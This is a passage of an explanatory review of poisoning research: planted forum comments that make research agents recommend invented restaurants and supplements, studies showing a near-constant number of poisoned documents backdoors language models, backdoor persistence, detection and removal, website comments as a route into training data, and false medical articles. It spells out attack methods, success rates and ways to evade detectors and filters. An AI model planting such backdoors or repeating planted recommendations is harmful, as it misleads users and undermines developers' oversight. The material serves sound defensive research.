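| Co-STORM | Full threads, three pages | 36% | 53% | 19% |
| STORM | Full threads, three pages | 76% | 41% | 31% |
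| OmniThink | Full threads, three pages | 62% | 30% | 18% |

When the search returned the altered page, 38% to 51% of reports named the invented item. No report named it when the page was missing from the results. Across all runs, the share was 22% to 37%. The paper's abstract wrongly describes the 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cite the attacker's text.

The main test favoured the attacker in some ways. The researchers chose each target by watching which pages the agent retrieved for the test questions, whereas a real attacker would have to estimate this from ordinary searches. The added words also always appeared in the snippet, but a real attacker can't choose which part of a long thread a search engine will show. The second test avoids the snippet problem, and the attack still worked fairly well. This was even though the added text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved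 and came at the end of each thread, where an agent is most likely to cut text off.

All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A better model might be less likely to accept a recommendation from a single commenter, but it would have less effect on how often the search engine returns the altered page.

As with other product promotion, the agents' legitimate sources did not contradict the lie. When the researchers asked about Mexican food near Austin, Co-STORM recommended an invented restaurant called Sol Azteca alongside several real ones. In another run, OmniThink praised Sol Azteca's salsas and cited the websites of two real restaurants, much as Search Assist had cited the ABC report.

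When the altered snippet reached them, Co-STORM named a fake roadside assistance service in 67% of reports and STORM did so in every report. For a fake cryptocurrency, the rates were 30% for Co-STORM and zero for STORM. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may be more cautious about an unknown cryptocurrency.

The researchers did not attack any live commercial system, because that would have meant publishing false content on the real web. They could only check which pages such systems cited for the same 176 questions. User-generated content received 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 3 of the 748 from OpenAI Deep Research. Gemini uses the kind of page that an attacker could alter, but the study does not show how often it would repeat a planted recommendation. OpenAI's system may avoid such pages, or it may read them without citing them.

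### A supplement that doesn't exist

After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit groups about medical supplements said that people were already trying such attacks on their forums. Zhang and colleagues responded by testing 460 questions adapted from posts in similar groups, all about compounds with little or no authoritative evidence that they work. The planted text described switching to a compound that doesn't exist.

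Co-STORM, the only agent in this test, received the altered text for 99 of the questions and named the fake compound in 46 of those reports (46%), or 10% of all the reports. The paper describes this as recommending the compound, but the test counted any mention. In the paper's one example, the report said that some users had switched to the fake compound and had better results, which many readers would still take as a recommendation.

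In the main test, by contrast, the altered pages never came up for questions about weight-loss supplements, probably because there are more sources on them than on obscure compounds.

### Blocking, filtering and checking

The simplest defence is to block user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and ran Co-STORM again. Co-STORM didn't search for replacements, so it retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. The reports' average score, as graded by a model, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

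The researchers still conclude that blocking harms quality. They argue that it removes real users' experience and that their grading method is poor at detecting this loss. This is plausible, particularly for questions about restaurants or cancelling a subscription, but their measurements are weak evidence for it. A more serious problem with blocking a list of platforms is that attackers can use sites that aren't on it, such as WKNA49 or Germain's own website.

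Filtering individual passages would preserve more of the useful material. One common method discards text that a language model predicts poorly, because some older attacks produce garbled passages. Zhang and colleagues tried three versions on 300 poisoned snippets and 300 ordinary, human-written ones. The poisoned snippets were slightly easier to predict, so the filter would tend to discard honest posts and keep planted ones. Reversing it wouldn't help much, because even the best version ranked a poisoned snippet as easier to predict than an ordinary one only 68% of the time.

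A language model could instead read each passage and judge whether it looks like promotion. The researchers estimate that this would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11% if it checked only user-generated pages, and by 33% to 61% if it checked everything. They don't report how many planted passages it would catch, so their results don't show whether this defence works. It would probably also reject some honest posts, because real users praise products too.

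The third defence looks for signs of manipulation in the finished report. Zhang and colleagues compared each poisoned report with a clean one for the same question. The two were more alike than clean reports for different questions on the same topic, so a filter looking for unusual reports would have little to detect. Comparing two clean reports for the same question would have given a fairer baseline. Still, an attack that adds one sentence to a page of accurate text is bound to be hard to find this way.

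None of these defences checks the recommendation itself. An agent could require a second source before it names a restaurant. That would reject many true claims, as in Metales and colleagues' simulation, and an attacker could get around it by adding the name to several pages. Looking up each name separately would catch carelessly invented restaurants, but an attacker could build a website for the restaurant.

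Moderators could protect every agent at once by deleting planted text from the original page, and some supplement groups have changed their practices for this reason. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long planted posts survive, but they mention an extreme case from Chinese Wikipedia, where a single editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history. No one exposed them for more than ten years.

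## The 250-document experiment: how much poison a language model needs

Deleting a planted Reddit comment protects agents that would have fetched it later, but not a model that has already trained on a copy. Earlier studies of pretraining generally assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues published in October 2025, found that the attacker needs something closer to a fixed number of documents. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

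### Why researchers expected a fixed share

Larger models train on more text, so they seemed likely to need more poison. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data to plant several kinds of hidden behaviour. At the document length Souly and colleagues later used, 0.1% is about 7,000 documents for a model trained on 12 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and about 155,000 for one trained on 260 billion.

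But Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so 0.1% always meant the same amount of poison. Their results were compatible with either rule. Telling the two apart required an experiment that kept the number of poisoned documents constant while increasing the amount of clean text.

### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a training budget efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as much text, which made eight combinations of model and corpus, with corpora ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus and repeated every run three times, for a total of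 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random text. The aim was to make a model write normally until the trigger appears and produce gibberish afterwards. Anthropic explains that gibberish is easy to measure during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is much harder to measure at that stage, because a model without safety training will often obey them anyway.

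To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote. A perplexity of 20 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. An increase in perplexity of more than 50 after the trigger made the text noticeably worse, and the team counted it as a successful attack.

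The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. By the end of training with 250, perplexity had risen by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the others. In the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models, the effect began after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with 100 may have had slightly too few.

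The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data, or one token in every 620,000. In the smallest model's standard corpus of 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035%. That share is more than 20 times larger, but the attack was no more effective.

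If this holds for larger models, growth in training data favours the attacker. A bigger corpus draws on more places where someone could plant a document, such as website comments, while the number of documents needed stays about the same. Anthropic is less pessimistic. It argues that the main obstacle is getting a page into a particular developer's corpus, not writing enough documents, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. Defenders also have an advantage because they can inspect the data and the trained model after the attacker has committed to an attack.

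### Other behaviours, other numbers

Gibberish is a crude behaviour, so the team also tested a more specific one, switching from English to German after the trigger. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples used in training. Each sample was less effective when many were packed into one batch, the group of texts used for a single parameter update. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour.

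Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests that included the trigger, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, mattered more. When GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German, changing the learning rate raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

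*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) replicated the result in 161 fine-tuning runs that varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. Its backdoor makes a model issue an extra, hidden command once the date in its instructions reaches a chosen year. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data. Chance had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs on the same data, with almost the same training loss, had attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

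| Test | Hidden behaviour | Clean data varied | Poisoned items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, four model sizes | Gibberish | 6 to 260 billion tokens | More than 100, at most 250 |
| Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switching to German | About 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B | Hidden extra command | 795 to 3,181 examples | At least 750, usually about 1,000 |

The number is therefore fixed only in that it barely grows with the amount of clean data. It still depends on the behaviour, the model and the training settings, so 250 is not a safe estimate for other attacks. Souly and colleagues' largest model was also far smaller than today's leading ones, and the gibberish it was trained to produce does little harm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could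 teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data.

### Dilution is not refutation

Adding clean documents to the training data dilutes the poison but does little to prevent a backdoor, because a model learns during pretraining to predict each token from the ones before it. The trigger never occurs in clean text, so no clean document trains the model to continue differently after it.

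In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in six open models and then continued training for 20 steps of 1,024 passages each, or about 20,000 passages in total. Training on clean text alone left the backdoors working. In other runs, 1% of the passages (about 205) contained one of the triggers followed by the passage's ordinary continuation, and this suppressed that trigger's backdoor. Writing these counterexamples required knowing the trigger.

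Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label, "7". The training data also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the researchers added the patch to new pictures of those four digits, the classifier classified 9.8% of them as 7. With 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched pictures of 0 to 4 added to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%.

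This probably happens because either the digit or the patch could explain the label in the poisoned pictures alone. The clean pictures rule out the digit, so the classifier learns to rely on the patch. The same thing happened in language models. In one test, adding 100,000 clean examples to 5,000 poisoned ones raised a hidden behaviour from 0% to 72% of replies to triggered prompts. The clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones closely, and unrelated material weakened the effect, so this is probably a bigger concern in fine-tuning than in pretraining on the whole web. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

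Clean examples also help hide a backdoor, which is easy to notice if it keeps going off without its trigger. In 31 of Pallakonda and colleagues' 36 successful runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the model issued the hidden command on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, this was true of only 7 of 27 successful runs.

### Attacks that do depend on the share

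When poisoning has no trigger, the proportion of clean data can matter. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that covertly conveyed fondness for a subject such as Catholicism. Using 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as using 4,000 in a set of 10,000, which is the same 40% share. Clean examples probably compete with poisoned ones here because both affect how the model answers ordinary questions.

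Attacks meant to damage a model in general also depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted text worsens a model's predictions of clean text. If ε is the corrupted share, the relative increase in perplexity was approximately

increase ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. Adding clean text lowers ε and so reduces the damage. In a simple, smooth model of training, a would normally be 2, and halving the corrupted share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. The researchers offer a tentative explanation based on the large influence of rare examples in language data.

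### What later training removes

Backdoors can fade even when nobody tries to remove them. Souly and colleagues continued training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the switch to German gradually became less reliable. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison. The clean text didn't contain the trigger, so the model was presumably forgetting the backdoor as unrelated updates changed the parameters the backdoor relied on. In the fine-tuning tests on Llama, training on enough clean examples after the poison brought the attack success rate close to zero.

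Training against the behaviour itself works faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the GPT-3.5 backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But a developer would have to guess which behaviour to train against.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the full training that turns a pretrained model into a commercial assistant. Evidence from other studies is mixed. Zhang and colleagues' 2024 study found that gibberish backdoors survived later training but that backdoors for bypassing safety rules mostly did not. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors could persist through safety training, particularly in larger models. By contrast, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that larger models retained less of a planted preference that had no trigger. After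 instruction training, the smallest models kept about 40% of the effect and the largest less than 15%.

The type of later training matters too. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, disabled a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that clean fine-tuning reduced attack success from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on model size. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, did not reliably remove what remained of the backdoor, and in one setting attack success rose from 6% to 12%. In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that backdoors from pretraining can also survive clean later training in models trained as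 agents.

### Finding a backdoor

Developers can't count on later training to remove a backdoor, so they need ways to find one without knowing the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that exploits three common signs:

- Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and the right prompts can make them reproduce fragments, including the trigger.
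- The trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and often makes its output much more predictable.
- Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, which makes guessing easier.

The scanner extracts memorised text and ranks suspicious phrases in it as possible triggers. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. The scanner requires access to the model's parameters and works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. It also depends on memorisation, which is not always strong. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model.

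Their alternative is a kind of cross-checking between models. They train a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then compare the two on a wider collection of prompts. Because the ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models differ most on prompts related to it.

For a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, the method's ranking of suspicious prompts scored 0.78, where 1 is perfect and a random order averaged 0.18. For a backdoor triggered by an arbitrary string, it scored 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. The researchers deliberately included prompts on topics close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. This argument is more plausible for Harry Potter than for an arbitrary string.

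For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters to compare detection methods. The defender knows which behaviour to worry about but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. The best method tried about 24,000 candidate tokens and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Methods that search for a trigger by mathematical optimisation never found the real one, but found strings that get round safety training in general.

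This test favoured the defender because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. Testing every three-token phrase from the same vocabulary would involve about 14 trillion candidates, although a single token of the phrase is sometimes enough. On one poorly protected model, 97% of random tokens already produced the unwanted behaviour, so the trigger's high rank was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

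An attacker who knows how a detector works can also design an attack to evade it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger from the parameters alone for all 14 backdoors in two small models. When the attacker adapted to the method, the method found none of 16 backdoors, and the attack still worked.

### Removing a backdoor

Removing parts of a model is a crude defense against backdoors. In models with backdoors against safety refusals, Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another. Attack success fell from about 21% to 10%, but scores on a general-knowledge test fell by about a quarter. Backdoors that made answers hostile were harder to remove. Cutting 90% of the heads raised their success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%, even though the models then scored no better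 than chance on the knowledge test.

More precise methods can also fail. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that detected a trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response to it, so disabling them might leave the backdoor working. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) reports that when a model is trained to forget the poisoned examples, the trigger often stays active but produces a different output. A developer who tested only for the original behaviour would think the backdoor was gone.

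Bouger and colleagues found a possible way to remove a backdoor without discovering its trigger. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training away a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French, as did training away backdoors that changed the text to upper or lower case. Developers could therefore plant and then remove their own backdoors in the hope of disabling an attacker's. The method mostly failed against backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence. Microsoft's scanner works best on fixed responses, so the two methods could complement each other.

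## Website comments as a route into training data

An attacker who needs only 250 documents still has to get them into a developer's training corpus. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found that an attacker could do this cheaply by buying abandoned web domains or timing edits to Wikipedia. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Victoria Graf and colleagues examined a much larger target, the comment sections of ordinary websites, and estimated how often a planted comment would survive developers' data cleaning before training.

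### Expired domains and timed edits

Many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, because publishing hundreds of millions of pictures would be expensive and could infringe copyright. Each user downloads the pictures from the original sites, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can put a different picture at the listed address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each, for $60. COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it was released, because compiling it had taken nearly a year.

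The researchers bought some of the domains and monitored the traffic without poisoning any public dataset. Over six months, they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images per target (0.00025% of the data) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The model misclassified 60% of the pictures they had targeted. They looked for signs that anyone had already used the attack and found none.

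The Wikipedia attack works because developers usually train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, called snapshots. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained at the moment of copying. The copying software went through articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article shortly before it was copied. From past edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. For other languages, the figure ranged from about 1% to 25%. In practice, bans and edit limits would probably have stopped anyone from reaching these figures.

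After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A downloader can then discard any image that doesn't match its hash. This stops the attack, but it also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in the Conceptual Captions 3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had presumably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional, and three datasets released after the paper had no hashes.

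For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended copying articles in random order, or waiting before finalising a snapshot so that editors could remove vandalism. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

A hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, so it is useful only if the file was trustworthy then. Common Crawl, which supplies most pretraining text, has no trusted version to compare with. Carlini and colleagues suggest that users could accept an item only if it appears on many websites. They acknowledge that an attacker could respond by poisoning more websites, which is the same problem that fake identities pose.

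### How many comments get through

Graf and colleagues looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl. In their own copies of the pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the open pipeline behind Dolma 3, a corpus for training the Olmo 3 models. For every million crawled pages, their rates imply the following:

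| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filtering stages together let through 5.5% of pages, and the whole process lets through about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages to get 250 planted documents into the corpus, which automated software could do.

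The figure of 186,000 assumes that the attacker chooses pages blindly, and most attempts fail only because the page has no comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300.

Other assumptions make the attack look easier than it is. The estimate assumes every page with comments would accept the attacker's comment, but only 23% of comment pages in a larger sample allowed posting without an account. Many sites also have spam filters or moderators, which don't show up in an archived page. The researchers did not post on real websites, so they could not measure how many comments these would block. The 250 documents in the backdoor experiment were also much longer than these comments, so 250 comments would contain much less poison and might not be enough.

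Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). The comparison is imperfect because the 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, including the many that the filters remove. If pages with comments pass the filters about as often as other pages, pages with a surviving comment would make up about 2% of the final corpus. Comment sections are therefore a much larger target than Wikipedia, although no attacker could post in all of them.

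The estimate also depends on a single pipeline. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) extracted text from the same pages with three different programs and then applied the same filters. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one program, only 39% passed with more than one. Filters differ even more. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran a sample of ordinary crawled pages through the pipelines of three well-known corpora, and 15.3% passed C4's, 8.7% FineWeb's and 0.2% DCLM's. An attack on another developer's corpus could take many times more than 186,000 attempts, or far fewer.

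### Why advertisements don't work

Anyone can also pay to put text on thousands of other people's pages through advertising, but the text of automated ads almost never reaches a crawler. Graf and colleagues examined over a million ad slots in Common Crawl and found no text ads. About 93% of the slots were empty, because ads normally load through JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software doesn't run.

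The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most of the ads now appeared, but inside frames from other websites, which browsers keep separate from the page's own text for security reasons. None of the ad text the researchers could extract came from an advertiser. This protection is accidental, and it may not apply to sponsored articles, which the study left out.

### What the comments do to a model

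To test the effect on models, Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one of two rivals: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. There was no trigger. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The largest model gave these results:

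| Planted share of training tokens | Prefers the favoured brand after pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

At the highest rate, the planted text raised the preference by 19 points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples. With 20 test questions for each pair of brands, a difference that small could be due to chance. The remaining bias shrank with model size, so the attack may be less of a threat to the much larger models most people use. The attack would matter more to a developer who builds on a pretrained model without this kind of fine-tuning.

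The researchers describe the poison as a share of the training text, but their results seem to depend more on its total amount. The 65-million-parameter model at the 0.1% rate and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.01% each trained on nearly 3 million planted tokens, and their preferences shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. With a tenth as much planted text, the shifts were 9.5 and 11.1 points. So a larger corpus may not dilute this kind of poison much either, although the share did seem to matter in the fine-tuning experiments on covert fondness for a subject.

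Either way, an attacker would need far more than 250 comments. If each comment is about 50 tokens long, the larger shift would require over 50,000 comments in the final corpus. At the survival rates above, the attacker would have to post about 1.4 million.

### Filters that judge style

Developers design quality filters to remove text that makes poor training material, not to detect false claims, so the filters can miss a false claim that is well written. Some filters are simple rules about length or punctuation. Others are classifiers that score each page after learning from examples rated by people or a language model. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) attributes much of the classifiers' benefit to the bad text they remove.

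The filters score whole pages, so the rest of the page also helps a planted comment get through. Pages with planted comments passed Dolma 3's filters 5.5% of the time, not much less than the 7.2% for pages with their original comments. The researchers had GPT-4.1 revise the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival, presumably because the rest of the page mattered more.

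Zhang and colleagues tested filters on deliberately incorrect text and code. Their main example was Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed such material, fluently written, to crawlers. Human annotators found defects in 66.5% of a sample of its code. The filters for StarCoder2, a model that writes code, let through 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the Poison Fountain code that passed, 65.2% was defective, so the filters barely changed the share of defective code.

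The service's text passed the filters less often. C4's filters let through 50.8% of it, FineWeb's 13.0% and DCLM's 0.1%. Most of the rejections came from a rule that most words in a document must contain a letter. This rule doesn't check for errors, and it rejected real technical documentation even more often. In another test, the researchers generated pages of incoherent text. FineWeb's filters let through 91.9% of the pages when the paragraphs ended with punctuation and 16.4% when they didn't.

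Common Crawl has already stored 564 distinct documents from Poison Fountain and two crawler traps, which are sites that generate endless pages to waste a crawler's time. One page from a trap is in the released FineWeb corpus. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on these documents, so their effect is unknown.

A change of style can also get a page past a filter. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model reword 100,000 web documents to read like Wikipedia articles without changing the information. Depending on the filter, about 5% to 7% of the reworded documents passed when the originals would have failed.

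Some developers do try to account for accuracy. The classifier for *Gaperon* (2025), a set of English and French models, was trained on ratings based partly on factual reliability and the use of credible sources. But a small classifier that reads one page at a time can't compare that page with other sources, so it can mostly judge only whether the page looks reliable.

### Rewriting the data

Another way to clean data is to have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before training. Graf and colleagues planted several kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page in the style of Wikipedia.

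| Planted text | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Instructions repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| A trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| The harmful answer itself | 70.0% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing preserves meaning, so it removes gibberish and odd trigger phrases but keeps most false claims. It is therefore a promising defence against the gibberish backdoor in the 250-document experiment, but it could make false claims harder to catch. The paraphrased text is more polished, which could help it pass a later quality filter, and different paraphrases of the same planted comment may no longer look like copies.

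### Defences against planted comments

The most direct defence Graf and colleagues propose is to handle comments separately from the rest of the page, either by removing them or by filtering them more strictly. The tools for this already exist. Trafilatura, the program that extracts FineWeb's text, has a setting that controls whether it keeps comments, and it keeps them by default, according to its *Core functions* documentation. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* describes a similar setting in the program used for Dolma 3.

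Removing comments would block most of this route if the software could detect them, which may be difficult on sites with unusual layouts. It would also remove honest comments, including corrections that readers post under inaccurate articles, and the discussions that are the main content of forums. Stricter filtering would preserve more of this material, but a filter based on writing style would still let through well-written lies.

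Developers could instead use provenance, meaning where a text came from, and give less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account. This doesn't require judging whether a comment is true. But it penalises a good article for having an open comment section, and an attacker could register accounts on other sites. Provenance is more useful when someone has already identified a source of poison. Reddit users had disclosed all three of the sources that Zhang and colleagues traced into Common Crawl, so a developer could have blocked them. Blocking known sources would miss a more secretive attacker.

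A third proposal is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag any new text from users. This is feasible because Common Crawl keeps its old releases and its index can locate each copy of a page, as *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes. However, pipelines may discard the copies needed for the comparison. For example, the pipeline in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) removes URLs that Common Crawl has visited before, so the comparison would have to happen before that step.

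New comments are usually honest, so a filter that rejected all of them would have a very high false-positive rate. A better filter would flag a claim that had appeared on many unrelated pages since the previous crawl, or accept a comment only if it was still there in a later crawl. Waiting for a later crawl gives moderators time to delete planted text, as with Wikipedia's snapshots, but it doesn't help on sites that nobody moderates.

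Website owners could also require people to log in before commenting. WordPress runs 85% of the comment pages in the study, and its default settings allowed anonymous comments when the researchers installed it on their own computers. Changing those defaults could protect many sites at once. But a login requirement only makes fake identities harder to create, and not much harder if software can create the accounts. It also discourages honest visitors, while most of the benefit goes to AI developers. And it does nothing about comments already in Common Crawl's archives, which developers can still use for training after a site has deleted them.

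## False medical claims and a check against a medical knowledge graph

Filters that judge web text by its style let well-written falsehoods through because they don't check claims against anything. Medicine is better placed than most fields to fix this, since databases already record much of what doctors know in a form software can search. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, trained models on a corpus containing false medical articles, then used such a database to screen the models' answers. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but it depends entirely on the database being right. An eye disease that a Swedish researcher invented in 2024 shows how a falsehood could get into such a database.

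### Poisoning a small part of a topic

The experiment used The Pile, a public dataset for training language models that combines web text with curated sources such as the medical archive PubMed. The technology site TechSpot describes the set-up. The researchers chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile had over 14 million references to these topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles. They then made versions of the dataset in which these articles replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields.

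Models trained on these versions were more likely to produce misinformation about the targeted topics. They also produced more harmful content about medical topics the attack had not targeted.

At least 99% of the material on the targeted topics was still the original text, so a majority vote among documents would have easily rejected the false articles. But training involves no such vote, so a majority of unpoisoned documents gives much weaker protection in training data than among retrieved passages, where a system like RobustRAG can count the answers.

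A smaller attack targeted vaccines alone. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* reports that harmful content rose by 4.8% when researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 false articles that cost $5 to generate. TechSpot reports that at this share over 7% of a model's answers contained incorrect information, but gives no rate for a clean model. A 4.8% rise is modest, though it could still affect many people if a popular chatbot had the same problem.

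Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. This estimate assumes the poisoned share of the training data stays at 0.001%. Fewer articles might be enough if the amount of poisoned data matters more than its share, as it seemed to in Graf and colleagues' tests with rival brands.

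The price also covers only writing the articles. An attacker still has to publish them and, what is harder, get them past a developer's filters. According to NYU Langone, the hospital where some of the researchers work, the team showed that an attacker could hide a fake article in a web page's code, where visitors wouldn't see it but a crawler might still copy it. The example was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

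According to TechSpot, neither instruction tuning nor changes to the prompt repaired the poisoned models. But in Graf and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on clean examples removed most of the planted preference. The two teams measured very different things, so it is hard to know how far either result would apply to a commercial chatbot.

### Why the benchmarks missed it

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. These benchmarks test whether a model can recall medical knowledge and reason with it, usually through multiple-choice questions. They don't measure how often a model makes false claims when it writes free-form advice.

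Medical benchmarks cover many topics, which hides damage to any single one. Suppose 1% of the questions concern vaccines, and the poisoned model gets an extra fifth of those wrong. Its overall score drops by 0.2 percentage points, which would look like noise.

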